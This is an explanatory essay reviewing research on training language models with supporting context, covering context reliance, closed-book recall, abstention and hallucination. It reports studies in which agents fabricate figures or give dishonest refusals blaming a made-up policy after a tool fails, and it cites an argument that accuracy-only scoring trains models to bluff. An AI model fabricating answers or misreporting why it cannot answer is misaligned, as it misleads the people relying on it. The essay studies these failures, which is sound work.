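# Does training with supporting context make language models depend on it, or more honest without it?

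## The question and how to test it

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Developers who turn such models into assistants often train them on examples whose input includes supporting context, which is text containing the facts needed for the answer, such as a retrieved document, a reference solution, or a tool's output. Models trained this way get better at using supporting context. It is less clear what they do when it is missing, which can happen in ordinary use when search or other tools fail.

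Suppose a company trains an assistant on several thousand questions from its staff, each with the relevant page of the company handbook and a good answer. Months later, an employee asks how many days of unused leave carry over into the next year. The handbook allows five, but document search returns nothing that day.

The assistant may answer "five", which would mean that training put the fact into its weights, the adjustable numbers inside the model, even though it could have copied the answer from the page every time. It may instead reply that it could not find the handbook page. This is called abstention, which means declining to answer or saying that needed information is missing. The assistant would have learned to take answers from the page and to give none when the page is missing. But no example in the company's data ended that way, so the habit would have to come from an earlier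 stage of training. Or the assistant may answer "ten days, with your manager's approval", because every leave question in training had a short, definite reply and it has learned to produce replies of that form. A specific, confident answer that neither the context nor the model's knowledge supports is called a confabulation.

A model can also make a less noticeable error when a search returns nothing, by treating "nothing found" as "nothing exists" and telling the employee that no leave carries over. *SilentProbe* (2026), a test of agents on live web services, found this kind of false negative in 41% of silent failures and a fabricated figure in 12%. One model answered that "5 to 7 million engineers work at US companies" after its tool returned nothing.

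Current systems differ widely in how often they abstain when a search finds no support for an answer. Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026), in *Search Engines Never Say No*, removed from a Wikipedia index every passage that could answer a given question, then had the search tool return a message that it had found nothing reliable. Two Qwen3 models abstained on at least 90% of the questions, and Claude Haiku 4.5 on 57% on average. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 abstained on about 3%. They answered from memory, and were right on 39% of the questions and wrong on slightly more. Search-R1, a 7-billion-parameter model whose training rewarded only exact matches with the right answer, abstained on fewer than 1%. In 72% of its wrong runs, its reasoning included a finding that no search had returned. Its reward gave no credit for answering "unknown", which may explain this behavior, but the agents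 also differ in size, maker and much else, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of training.

### What training rewards

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes the basic procedure. The model reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one). The training algorithm then adjusts the weights to make the token that actually came next more probable. Pretraining repeats this over an enormous body of text. A model can better predict the last words of "The author of 'A Room of One's Own' is Virginia Woolf" if its weights hold that fact, so it learns facts during training.

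A model's parametric knowledge is what it can recall from its weights without help from the input. A closed-book test measures this by giving the model only the question. *NanoKnow* (2026) compared closed-book and open-book scores for nanochat, a family of small open models. The larger versions answered more questions closed-book, and every version did much better with a passage containing the answer.

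Supervised fine-tuning continues the same procedure on a smaller set of instructions and correct responses. Context-augmented training includes supporting context in those examples, while context-free training omits it. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020) introduced retrieval-augmented generation, in which a retriever finds passages in a collection of documents and the model answers with those passages in its input. This lets the owner update the system's knowledge by replacing the documents.

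The effect of context on learning shows up in the arithmetic of a single token. The loss, the quantity that training reduces, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability p that the model gave to the correct token:

loss = −ln p

The model computes its probabilities from raw scores called logits, one per token. The gradient of the loss with respect to the correct token's logit is p − 1, where p is the probability the model gives that token. The size of the gradient determines how strongly training pushes the logit up. Suppose the model gives "five" a probability of 0.01 when it sees only the leave question, and 0.9 when the handbook page comes before the question.

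| | Probability of "five" | Loss | Size of the gradient on its logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.99 |
| Question with handbook page | 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.1 |

With the page present, the gradient on the logit is about a tenth as large. This ratio is only a rough guide, because the change to any one weight also depends on how sensitive the logit is to that weight, which varies with the input. Training without the page also reaches a gradient of 0.1, but only once the weights alone produce the probability of 0.9, and by then the model has learned the fact.

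The argument so far assumes a model that can already read an answer off a page. If the model cannot yet do so, the loss starts high even with the page supplied, and training can lower it either by storing the fact or by improving the model's ability to copy from the page. Better copying helps on every example in the dataset, whereas storing the carry-over rule helps only on questions about carry-over. *Information Abundance Paradox* (Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi, 2026) generalizes this into the hypothesis that relevant information in the training context reduces the pressure to encode it in the weights, and so raises context reliance, the extent to which the supplied context, rather than parametric knowledge, determines an answer. Some pressure to store the fact remains, and over many repetitions the model can still learn it.

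The same arithmetic suggests the opposite for honesty, where training with context may do less harm. Training lowers the score of every token other than the target, and the gradient on each of those scores equals the token's current probability. If the model gives the opening word of "I don't know" a probability of 0.30 on the bare question, context-free training pushes that word's score down with a gradient of 0.30, even though the model did not know the answer. With the page in the input, the same word might have a probability of 0.01, and training would barely change its score. Fine-tuning on bare questions about unfamiliar facts may therefore teach a model to answer without support, while fine-tuning with the page teaches it to answer when a page is there. Only experiments can show whether the model keeps the two situations apart afterwards, because the same weights serve both and a habit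 of always answering could spread from questions with documents to questions without them.

### The test grid

An experimenter can test what a model has learned by asking it the same question with different contexts. Four conditions cover most situations that arise in use.

| Context at test time | In the leave example | A good response |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting | The page that gives five days | "Five" |
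| Absent | No document at all | "Five" if the weights hold it, otherwise abstention |
| Insufficient | A page on sick leave | "Five" if the weights hold it, otherwise abstention |
| Conflicting | An old page that gives ten days, while the weights hold five | Depends on the instructions; ideally, a note that something is off |

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives an exact definition that separates supporting from insufficient context. A context is sufficient if and only if some plausible answer to the question exists given the information in it. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" is on topic but insufficient for the question of which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. The definition does not require the answer to be true, so the outdated handbook page counts as sufficient, which is one reason to give conflicting context its own row.

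Models respond very differently to absent and insufficient context, even though the input lacks the needed fact in both cases. In the study by Chandradevan and colleagues, Qwen3-8B abstained on 12.3% of the unanswerable questions from HotpotQA, a set that requires combining facts from several Wikipedia articles, when the search tool returned its best matches, all of them irrelevant. It abstained on 97.3% when the tool instead returned a message that it had found nothing. Across all the agents, 65% of the wrong answers given when the tool returned irrelevant passages copied a phrase from one of them. Joren and colleagues saw a related pattern in 2024 models. Gemini 1.5 Pro abstained on every question without retrieval and on 18.6% with it. Some of that drop is appropriate, because many of the retrieved texts contained the answer, but all the models they tested also gave many wrong answers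 when the text was insufficient.

In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, Setiawan (2026) ran nearly this whole grid on three small models, with the same questions in each condition. For the conflicting case, he replaced the singer Tami Lynn with Anne Archer in a passage that answered "Who sang 'I'm gonna run away from you'?" When told to abstain if the context was not enough, the models answered at most 3% of questions whose passages lacked the answer but 41.6% of those with altered passages, a difference that a single score for "bad context" would have hidden.

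A doctored passage creates a knowledge conflict only if the model's parametric knowledge gives a different answer. A model that has never heard of the song has no reason to suspect the passage. In this row, a model that repeats "Anne Archer" is faithful, because it says only what the supplied context supports, but it is wrong. Setiawan counts any answer to a doctored passage as a failure, even a correct one, because he is testing whether the model notices unreliable text. Uzunoglu and colleagues mark answers against the truth, so a model that ignores the passage and recalls the right singer would pass under their rule and fail under Setiawan's.

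### Accuracy and honesty

A useful score for each condition includes at least the shares of questions that the model answers correctly, answers wrongly and declines to answer. Many studies report only the share correct. The invented figures below show what this leaves out, using two models that take the same closed-book test of 100 questions.

| | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Right when it answers |
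|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious model | 20 | 5 | 75 | 80% |
| Guessing model | 20 | 80 | 0 | 20% |

The two models have the same accuracy, but an employee could rely on most of what the cautious model says and on very little of what the guessing model says. Suppose that after context-augmented training, the cautious model gets ten fewer answers right. Its accuracy score falls from 20 to 10 whether it now abstains on those ten questions or answers them with confident errors. In both cases it has become less knowledgeable, but only in the second has it also become less honest.

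Pairs like this also occur in real results. Chandradevan and colleagues report that on the HotpotQA questions, when the tool returned a message saying it had found nothing, Haiku 4.5 was right from memory 4.0% of the time and Search-R1 4.3%, but Haiku was wrong 15.3% of the time and Search-R1 95.0%. Their string-matching scorer somewhat overcounts wrong answers, but not by enough to account for the gap.

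Scoring only accuracy can even rank such models in the wrong order. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compare a model that signals uncertainty whenever it is unsure with an otherwise similar model that always guesses. If a right answer earns one point and any other response earns none, the model that guesses scores higher, because some of its guesses are right. They argue that developers who tune models to do well on such tests train them to bluff.

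Three-way scoring still can't separate confabulation from honest mistakes, since a wrong answer may come from a false belief that the model absorbed in pretraining. The rate of wrong answers is therefore only an upper limit on the rate of confabulation. Repeating the question helps to tell the two apart, because a model tends to give the same answer when it holds a false belief and to vary its answer when it is guessing. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, with a request to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates.

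Another way is to ask only for facts that no model could have memorised. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) invented facts such as account balances and stock levels, then forced Gemini 2.5 Flash to call a tool that returned nothing usable. Any value the model stated as fact was therefore a fabrication. Under a prompt typical of deployed assistants, the model responded dishonestly in 0% of cases when the tool reported an error, 8.1% when it reported success with an empty result, and 45.3% when the value was blacked out. The dishonest responses include refusals that blame a made-up policy or a missing ability when in fact the tool had failed. Abstaining can therefore still mislead, as when an assistant falsely tells the employee "I am not allowed to discuss leave".

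Hedging also complicates the test, because a wrong answer with a clear warning does less harm than one stated flatly. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found no hedge in 75.3% of wrong answers. Hedges were also a weak sign of error, since 64.0% of hedged answers were wrong, compared with 40.2% of unhedged ones. Studies that ask models to state their confidence as a number can measure calibration, which is how closely that confidence matches how often the model is right. This is a finer test than counting abstentions, but fewer studies of training context include it.

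### How training and use can differ

In the leave example, the facts were in the input during training but are missing later. The arithmetic above applies directly, so recall should be weaker than if the model had been trained without context. The direct test is to fine-tune two copies of the same model, one with context and one without, and test both on the grid.

A different mismatch arises when the facts shaped the training answer but never appeared in the model's input. For example, the company's staff might write each answer with the handbook open, but leave the page out of the training examples. Researchers call such information privileged context, and some use it on purpose. In *From Lookups to Lessons* (2026), a teacher model reads retrieved evidence and a student model learns to match its predictions without that evidence. This kind of training puts the most pressure on the model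 to store facts, but also carries the greatest risk of teaching it to state things it has no way of knowing.

The context in training may also have been unnecessary because the model could already answer without it. If half the company's questions concern public holidays, which any pretrained model can list, the handbook page hardly changes the loss on those questions and the model gets little practice in reading it. Training may then produce a model that makes little use of its documents. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) cites experiments by Goyal and colleagues in which training on many answers that the model already knew increased its reliance on parametric knowledge. Two datasets can therefore look identical, with a document beside every question, yet one can increase reliance on context while the other reduces it. An experimenter has to run the closed-book test both before and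 after training to tell them apart.

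## The same model tuned with and without context

In the most direct comparison, *Instruction Tuning with and without Context*, Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two copies each of three open models (Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B), one with supporting passages and one without. The copies trained with passages became better at using them and worse at answering without them. The study did not measure how often either copy abstains or makes something up.

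### How the two copies differ

Both copies went through instruction tuning, a form of supervised fine-tuning. The roughly 29,000 pairs of instructions and responses come from the training data of *Self-RAG* (2023), a method that trains a model to retrieve documents and critique its own answers. That set had 150,000 pairs, drawn from general instruction datasets and collections of factual questions. Lee and colleagues kept only pairs with a relevant passage, using a filter from *Semiparametric Token-Sequence Co-Supervision* (2024). They then dropped pairs for which they could not generate the false version needed for a later experiment.

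*Context-Informed Grounding Supervision* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, includes a sample of the data. The instruction is "Generate a fact about recycling", and the target response is that Europe recycled 3.67 million tonnes of plastic waste in 2018, equal to more than 90 billion bottles. The context-free copy trains on only this instruction and response. The context-trained copy also gets a passage on recycling in the European Union that contains both figures. Within the assistant's turn, each sourced sentence directly follows the passage that supports it.

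Training minimizes one of two losses:

Context-free: L(θ) = −E [ Σ log P(tₖ | i, t₁ … tₖ₋₁) ]

Context-augmented: L(θ) = −E [ Σ log P(tₖ | i, c, t₁ … tₖ₋₁) ]

Here θ stands for the model's weights, which determine P. The instruction is i, the passage is c, and tₖ is the k-th token of the response. E is the average over training examples. Each term in the sums is the single-token loss from the leave example, and both sums cover only response tokens. The passage therefore helps the model predict the response, but the model isn't trained to predict the passage. In the recycling example, the context-free copy must make "3.67" more probable even though nothing in its input suggests that number, whereas the context-trained copy can take it from the passage.

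### With the passage supplied

Lee and colleagues tested both copies on eleven datasets with the relevant text in the input. On ten of them, a response counts as correct if the right answer appears anywhere in it. The eleventh, CORG, is a set of documents with complex, interrelated facts, and its stricter score requires an unambiguous answer.

| Base model | Context-free average | Context-trained average | Datasets where context training scored lower |
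|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 52.9 | 59.2 | T-REx (69.8 to 60.2), SWDE (82.3 to 81.0) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.7 | 61.5 | Natural Questions (48.0 to 46.2) |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 60.2 | 66.5 | HotpotQA (60.0 to 54.2), SQuAD (62.7 to 60.5) |

The average gain is 5.5 points. Context training scored lower in five of the 33 comparisons, each on a different dataset, so the losses do not point to one kind of question that it handles badly. The paper gives one score per comparison and no measure of variation between training runs, so the smaller differences could be noise. The 9.6-point drop on T-REx is harder to dismiss as noise, and the paper does not explain it.

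The most consistent gain by far came on NQ Conflict, whose passages contradict the facts. Context training added 21.0 points for Llama 2, 11.6 for Llama 3.1 and 12.8 for Qwen. This test counts the passage's answer as correct, so the score measures faithfulness to the passage, not truth. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that a model with strong grounding may also rely on incorrect or harmful context.

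How often a tuned model follows a false statement also depends on how the statement is presented. *Rewired or Gated?* (2026) finds that instruction-tuned models reject a false fact more often than the same models before tuning when the false fact is simply substituted for the true one. The difference nearly disappears when a coherent passage supports the false fact. Results on one style of misleading document may therefore not apply to another.

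The gain from context training does not seem to shrink as models get larger. The comparison was repeated on Qwen models of 14 and 32 billion parameters with LoRA, which saves compute by training small added matrices and leaving the original weights unchanged. The eleven scores average 60.9 without context in training and 66.0 with it for the smaller model, and 66.4 and 71.6 for the larger. Context training did not reduce general ability either. On eight standard tests of language and reasoning, Llama 3.1 averaged 68.4 after training with context and 68.2 after training without it.

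As the authors raised the number of retrieved passages to 20, the context-trained copy of Llama 3.1 stayed ahead, but its lead narrowed. They suggest that a model that tends strongly to use its context is more easily distracted by irrelevant text. This experiment is their closest test of insufficient context, and every training example had a relevant passage.

The text experiments do not include the model as it was before tuning, so the comparison cannot show how much of the gap is improvement from context training and how much is damage from context-free training. Damage is plausible, because Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Loss of Context Awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* that ordinary instruction tuning can weaken a model's ability to extract and understand information in the user's input. The first version of their paper (2024) also reports that examples which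 depend on context are rare in all three instruction datasets they examined. Some of the 5.5-point gap may therefore reflect ability that the base model already had and context training preserved.

### Evidence from inside the models

When a language model produces a token, its attention weights set how much each earlier token contributes to the computation. Lee and colleagues split the text into the passage, the response so far and everything else, then recorded which part received the highest attention weight for each new token. They used Natural Questions, a set of real search queries with answers from Wikipedia.

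| Part with the highest attention | Context-free copy | Context-trained copy |
|---|---|---|
| Passage | 23.6% | 60.6% |
| Response so far | 51.1% | 31.7% |
| Everything else | 25.3% | 7.7% |

The loss has no term for attention, so this shift is a side effect of training on responses that a passage helps to predict. It fits the claim that the context-trained copy relies more on documents, but doesn't prove it, because a model can attend heavily to a token and take little information from it. Answer length could also affect the comparison, since each copy writes its own answers and longer ones give it more of its own text to attend to.

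The second measure compares hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer of a model passes to the next. The authors ran Llama 3.1 on the same questions with and without the passage and computed the cosine similarity of the two sets of states:

cosine similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The result is 1 when the lists a and b point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. It averaged 0.83 across layers for the context-free copy and 0.55 for the context-trained copy, whose values fell to about 0.3 in the early layers. Adding a passage therefore changes the context-trained copy's internal processing much more, and the change appears early.

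Low similarity shows only that adding the passage changed the model's states. The paper interprets this as active use of the passage, but an irrelevant passage might change the states just as much, and the paper doesn't report that control. The difference could also come from the runs without a passage, since the context-trained copy never had to respond to an instruction alone in training and may process one oddly.

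Changing a fact in the passage and checking whether the answer changes to match is a better test of reliance, because it shows whether the passage's content determined the output. The NQ Conflict results come close to such a test and agree with the internal measures, so greater context reliance is a fairly safe conclusion. These results don't show how the model behaves without a passage.

### With the passage removed

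When Lee and colleagues withheld the passages, the copy tuned without context scored higher instead, on average. This closed-book average covers nine of the eleven datasets, leaving out NQ Conflict, whose false answers no model could be expected to recall, and CORG.

The size of the drop is uncertain because the authors plot it as bars and give no numbers, even in the appendix. In the 2025 version, which covers five datasets, they describe the context-trained model's closed-book scores as "similar to or worse than" those of the alternatives. In a related experiment that varied the share of training examples with context, they call the drop in closed-book scores slight.

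The LoRA experiment on Llama 3.1 allows a rough estimate of how far the context-trained copy trails the context-free copy on questions without passages. Averaged over tests with and without passages, the context-trained copy scored 52.9, and a system that sends each question to the better-suited copy scored 54.5. These two scores differ only because of the questions without passages, which make up half the average, so the closed-book gap should be twice the difference, or 3.2 points. However, the same calculation with the context-free copy's average of 50.2 implies that training with context adds 8.6 points when passages are present, while the individual scores give a gain of 2.7. The reported averages are therefore not fully consistent, and the 3.2-point estimate is very tentative.

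The authors' explanation matches the gradient argument that training does less to make a model store an answer it can read from a passage. Their design does not exclude two other explanations. First, the context-trained copy was fine-tuned only on examples with a passage before the response, so it may fail to produce a fact it holds when the test gives it a bare question. Second, the context-free copy may have practiced answering the same kind of question that the test uses. In the filtered set from *Semiparametric Token-Sequence Co-Supervision*, 12,306 of the 42,932 examples come from Natural Questions, which is also one of the test sets. If the 29,000 examples have a similar mix, the context-free copy was trained to answer thousands of these questions from memory.

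The result of one variant fits the storage explanation but could have another cause. This copy of Llama 3.1 was trained with the passages in the same place, but the loss covered the passages as well as the responses. Predicting a passage requires knowledge in the weights when earlier input doesn't reveal it, so this copy should store more, and it did match or beat the ordinary context-trained copy on closed-book questions. But it had also learned to write a passage before answering. If it did so at test time, the format would have been familiar, and the extra text would have given the right answer another chance to appear and be counted as correct.

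This variant used supplied passages less well, though the two versions of the paper differ on how much less. In the published version, it averages 55.9 with passages, below even the context-free copy's 57.7. In the earlier version, *Context-Informed Grounding Supervision*, what appears to be the same setup averages 59.2. Most of the difference comes from NQ Conflict, where the score is 67.0 in the earlier version and 47.0 in the published one.

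These results all measure accuracy. Responses are scored only on whether they contain the right answer, so an admission such as "I could not find the handbook page" and a wrong answer such as "ten days, with your manager's approval" both count as failures. Neither the published paper with its appendices nor the 2025 version measures abstention, stated confidence or how often the model makes up answers when it has no context. The study shows that training with context increases dependence on context, but it doesn't test whether that training affects honesty.

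The closed-book drop is no evidence of dishonesty, since the lost answers may have become abstentions. The context-free copy could be the less honest one, because examples like the one on recycling train it to state precise figures that it may not know. Lee and colleagues also began with pretrained models that had not yet gone through the later training that teaches assistants to decline questions. Even a direct test of abstention on these copies would therefore provide little evidence about whether context training weakens that habit in an assistant that already has it.

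### Training on true and false facts

The researchers made a false version of every training example so that they could test what each copy stores using facts the models did not already hold. For true-or-false questions, they flipped the answer. For free-form questions, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote a plausible wrong answer and about 100 words of fake Wikipedia text to support it. A fresh GPT-4o session then checked that the text supported the false answer. The final set has about 24,000 free-form examples and 5,000 true-or-false ones.

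They then trained four copies of the model, one for each combination of true or false facts with or without passages. To build the test, they sampled 1,000 examples and had GPT-5 reword them as fill-in-the-blank sentences, so that a model could not succeed just by repeating a memorized string. They tested each copy on the true and false versions, with and without a passage.

The copy trained on false facts without passages lost much of what it had known and gave many of the false answers from memory. The copy trained on the same false facts with passages kept more of its original knowledge and learned less of the false material. Whenever a passage was available at test time, the copies trained with passages did better, whether the passage was true or false.

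The copy tuned without context forgot more than the copy tuned with it, although the 2025 version suggests that context training leads to gradual forgetting. Context training seems to change the weights less, which protects old facts but also slows the learning of new ones.

Whether that is good depends on whether the old fact or the new one is right. If the assistant's weights hold the correct allowance of five days and the training data wrongly says ten, training with the page in view preserves more of the correct answer. But if the company has changed the rule to ten, the same training leaves the outdated "five" in the weights, and the assistant may state it confidently when the search fails. The experiment applies equally to both cases because the training signal doesn't distinguish a false fact from a recent one. It measures which answer the model recalls, but again doesn't test whether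 the model would admit to being unsure.

The 2025 version also tested whether the kind of fact used in training affects how well a model uses passages later. It compared three copies of Llama 2 trained with context, on the eleven datasets with passages supplied. The copy trained on the original facts averaged 59.2, and the one trained on false facts averaged 53.6. The third, trained on facts about invented entities, averaged 47.1 when calculated from its individual scores, though the paper's text gives 49.1. Both figures are below the 52.9 averaged by the copy trained without context.

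This is surprising, because a model can't learn to answer questions about unfamiliar facts without using the passage, so training on them should give it the most practice. Even on NQ Conflict, where the task is to follow a false passage, training on false passages gave a lower score (62.6) than training on true ones (75.1). But the three datasets differ in more than familiarity. GPT-4o wrote the passages about invented entities from a list of generated relations, so they may resemble the test passages less than real Wikipedia text does. The result casts doubt on whether unfamiliar training facts are enough to teach good use of context, but it does not isolate the cause.

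### From documents to images

A vision-language model answers questions about images by converting each image into input for a language model. Lee and colleagues asked whether a language model trained to use passages would also stay closer to what an image shows. They attached the same image encoder to each copy, then trained all the resulting models identically on images, so that only the original text training differed.

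Most results favored the context-trained copies. On LLaVA-Wild, where GPT-4 grades open-ended answers about images, they led by an average of 8.8 points, and by 18.1 when GPT-4 was told to penalize invented details heavily. On ImageInWords, a test of detailed descriptions, 57.2% of the facts stated by the context-trained copy of Llama 3.1 were accurate, compared with 52.6% for the context-free copy, and its descriptions covered at least as much. The gap was widest late in a description, where the context-free copy became less accurate. In one example, the context-free copy described an arcade machine and then added two people who were not in the picture.

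The results on AMBER, a benchmark that tests image descriptions for invented objects, are more mixed than Lee and colleagues report. Its CHAIR measure is the share of objects mentioned in a description that are not in the image, and its Hal measure is the share of descriptions that contain at least one such object. *AMBER* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the benchmark, defines Hal as a rate of hallucination and marks lower as better, but Lee and colleagues print an upward arrow beside it, as if higher were better.

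| Base model | CHAIR, context-free to context-trained | Hal, context-free to context-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 9.3 to 7.3 | 38.8 to 30.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.1 to 8.6 | 39.8 to 47.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8.5 to 7.2 | 34.4 to 40.2 |

The arrow is probably wrong, and context training probably made Hal worse for two of the three models. The arrow could be right if the column holds some other quantity, such as the share of descriptions with no invented object, but results from the original benchmark make this less likely. There, a model called InstructBLIP had a CHAIR of 8.8 and a Hal of 38.2, very close to the copies tuned without context here. The benchmark's combined score does not show whether Hal got worse, because its formula leaves Hal out.

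CHAIR can fall while Hal rises if descriptions get longer. If 9.1% of mentioned objects are false and errors are independent, a description of five objects has a 38% chance of containing at least one false object. With an error rate of 8.6% and seven objects, the chance is 47%. Longer descriptions would fit the Qwen result, since the share of real objects it mentioned rose by 3.8 points. For Llama 3.1 that share rose by only 0.8 points, so its errors may instead have been spread over more descriptions. In both cases, the models made fewer errors per object mentioned, but more of their descriptions contained an error.

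The copy of Llama 3.1 that was also trained with loss on the passages had a Hal of 37.0, the lowest of the three variants, and the same CHAIR as the ordinary context-trained copy. The training that produced the strongest use of text passages also produced the most image descriptions with an invented object.

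## Varying how much useful context the model sees in training

Lee and colleagues compared training with passages to training without them, so the inputs to their two copies of the model differed in format as well as in information. Uzunoglu and colleagues (August 2026, listed in some indexes as *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch*) kept the format fixed and varied how many of the supplied documents were useful. Models trained with a larger number of useful documents became better at answering with documents and, in most cases, worse at answering without them. Uzunoglu and colleagues call this pattern context addiction, meaning that a model does well with useful context and deteriorates when it is absent or misleading.

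### The fine-tuning experiment

The questions cover law, health, economics and psychology, and come from MMLU-Pro, a set of hard exam questions with up to ten answer choices each. Within each subject, 80% of the questions were used for training and the other 20% for testing.

For every question, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote eight self-contained background sentences that support the correct answer. The paper calls each sentence a document. For example, one psychology question asks which condition is most likely to produce symptoms similar to anxiety, and the answer is hyperthyroidism. A supporting document states that an overactive thyroid gland produces too much hormone.

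In the main comparison, every training question came with eight documents, of which zero, four or eight were from the question's own subject. The rest came from another subject, so a psychology question might follow eight sentences about economics. The models were Qwen3 models of five sizes, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, fine-tuned using LoRA with the loss computed only on the answer. Each model was also tested before tuning and after tuning on questions with no documents.

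In the paired comparison, the context-trained copy was first given questions without documents at test, so the unfamiliar format could have affected its answers. This design addresses that problem because the models trained on irrelevant documents also had eight documents in front of every training question, which makes a bare question equally unfamiliar to them. If they still do better closed-book than models trained with more useful context, the unfamiliar format alone cannot explain the difference.

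### Scores without documents

The table gives closed-book accuracy in percent, averaged over the four subjects.

| Model | Untuned | Tuned without documents | 0 of 8 relevant | 4 of 8 relevant | 8 of 8 relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 23.4 | 32.3 | 28.6 | 26.1 | 23.2 |
| 1.7B | 39.7 | 40.8 | 40.6 | 39.3 | 37.0 |
| 4B | 50.0 | 55.8 | 54.4 | 51.4 | 49.1 |
| 8B | 57.9 | 57.6 | 57.6 | 56.4 | 55.9 |
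| 14B | 63.5 | 64.1 | 64.7 | 62.3 | 58.4 |

Increasing the number of relevant documents from zero to eight lowered accuracy by 5.4, 3.6, 5.3, 1.7 and 6.3 points, in order from the smallest model to the largest. The trend was statistically significant for every size except 8B. The reported percentages are consistent with test sets of roughly 140 to 180 questions per subject, so the 8B model's drop is around ten questions out of about 600. The appendix on fine-tuning also mentions no repeated runs, so the differences between model sizes may not be reliable.

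The untuned scores suggest a milder effect than the word "addiction" implies. After training with eight relevant documents, the 0.6B model scored 0.2 points below its untuned version, and the 4B model scored 0.9 points below. Training on the same questions without the documents raised their scores by 8.9 and 5.8 points, so these two models mainly missed an improvement rather than lost knowledge. Only the 14B model fell far below its untuned score, by 5.1 points.

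The test questions were also new to the models, so they could answer only from what they had learned in pretraining, apart from any facts that training and test questions happened to share. The drop therefore suggests that context-trained models had less practice recalling what they already knew. In the leave example, the concern is instead whether the assistant remembers a rule that appeared in its training data. Testing whether these models stored the facts in their training questions would have required asking them those same questions again without documents.

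Training on four relevant documents out of eight gave a much better trade-off than training on eight relevant ones. Averaged over the five sizes, it raised accuracy with supporting documents by 10.5 points over training on irrelevant ones, compared with 10.6 points for eight relevant documents. Closed-book accuracy fell by 2.1 points instead of 4.5. A developer who mixes useful and useless documents in training might therefore keep nearly all of the benefit and lose less than half as much closed-book accuracy, at least when each useful document is a sentence written to support the answer.

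### Scores with right and wrong documents

For the conflicting condition, Gemini wrote eight plausible sentences that steer the reader toward a wrong answer without naming it. In the anxiety question, one sentence suggests that long-term malaise may be mistaken for an anxiety state, which points toward Addison's disease. Each cell below gives accuracy with supporting documents, then with conflicting ones.

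| Model | Untuned | 0 of 8 relevant | 8 of 8 relevant | Growth of the gap, from 0 to 8 relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 60.7 / 15.3 | 47.7 / 25.6 | 73.8 / 8.9 | 42.8 |
| 1.7B | 73.9 / 25.0 | 68.5 / 32.2 | 79.6 / 17.7 | 25.6 |
| 4B | 82.2 / 34.6 | 81.2 / 39.0 | 87.8 / 22.3 | 23.3 |
| 8B | 85.6 / 37.3 | 84.1 / 41.5 | 89.7 / 23.5 | 23.6 |
| 14B | 85.4 / 36.9 | 86.3 / 43.0 | 89.8 / 28.5 | 18.0 |

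Uzunoglu and colleagues measure context reliance as the gap between the two scores. The gap grew significantly at every model size, and by far more than closed-book accuracy fell. But some of the growth comes from the comparison group, which was trained on irrelevant documents. That training made the 0.6B model worse at using good documents and more resistant to bad ones, which shrank its gap from 45.4 points to 22.1. Compared with the untuned models, training on eight relevant documents widened the gap by 12.8 to 19.5 points.

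With supporting documents at test time, models tuned on eight irrelevant documents per question scored within two points of models tuned on no documents. The scores therefore do not support the idea that irrelevant documents taught the comparison group to ignore documents. Fine-tuning small models on answers that the input does not help to predict seems enough on its own to weaken their use of documents, as Wang, Bai and colleagues found for ordinary instruction tuning.

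The extra reliance lowers accuracy when the documents are wrong. After training on eight relevant documents, the 8B model answered 55.9% of questions correctly with no documents and 23.5% with conflicting ones. Before tuning, its accuracy fell less, from 57.9% to 37.3%. None of the training documents was misleading, so training did not reward checking documents against what the model had already learned.

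### What the scores leave out

This multiple-choice test, like Lee and colleagues' scoring, counts an abstention as wrong, so a five-point drop in accuracy does not show whether the model has become more willing to make things up. The training answers also included no abstentions. The paper reports only accuracy, although calibration could have been measured from the probability each model gave its chosen option.

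A more technical concern is that the training setup cut every example off at 1,024 tokens, removing text from the end. The answer comes last, so an overlong example would have lost the only part that carried a training signal. This probably happened rarely. Each set of eight documents has a median length of 163 to 201 tokens, depending on the subject and type of document, and at least three quarters of the sets in every group have 225 tokens or fewer. That leaves about 800 tokens for the question and its options. The appendix does not give the longest cases, but truncation is unlikely to explain the results.

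This experiment shows that relevance matters, but the same figures show that its inputs were only a few hundred tokens long. The claim about long contexts in the paper's subtitle, *Long-Context Training Undermines Parametric Knowledge*, therefore depends on the pretraining experiment.

### Longer windows in pretraining

A model's context window is the amount of text it can process at once. Uzunoglu and colleagues trained models of 20, 55, 259 and 750 million parameters from scratch, with windows from 512 to about 32,000 tokens. They trained each model on 10 billion tokens in total, from four passes over a set of long Project Gutenberg books. Each book had at least 65,536 tokens, so a longer window always contained more of the same book.

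Average accuracy on eleven closed-book multiple-choice tests rose until the context window reached about 2,048 tokens, then fell. SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, peaked at the same length. Next-word prediction kept improving up to about 8,192 tokens. The turning points were statistically significant at all four model sizes, and the pattern also appeared with two other ways of encoding token position. The decline can't be due to a lack of computing power, because training with longer windows used more. The 259-million-parameter model took 28 GPU-hours to train with the shortest window and 83 with the longest.

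It is less clear that the decline reflects a loss of stored facts. Some of the tests hardly measure factual knowledge. In WinoGrande, for instance, the model has to identify which noun a pronoun refers to. Others, such as the medical exam questions in MedQA, are probably far too hard for a small model trained only on Project Gutenberg books.

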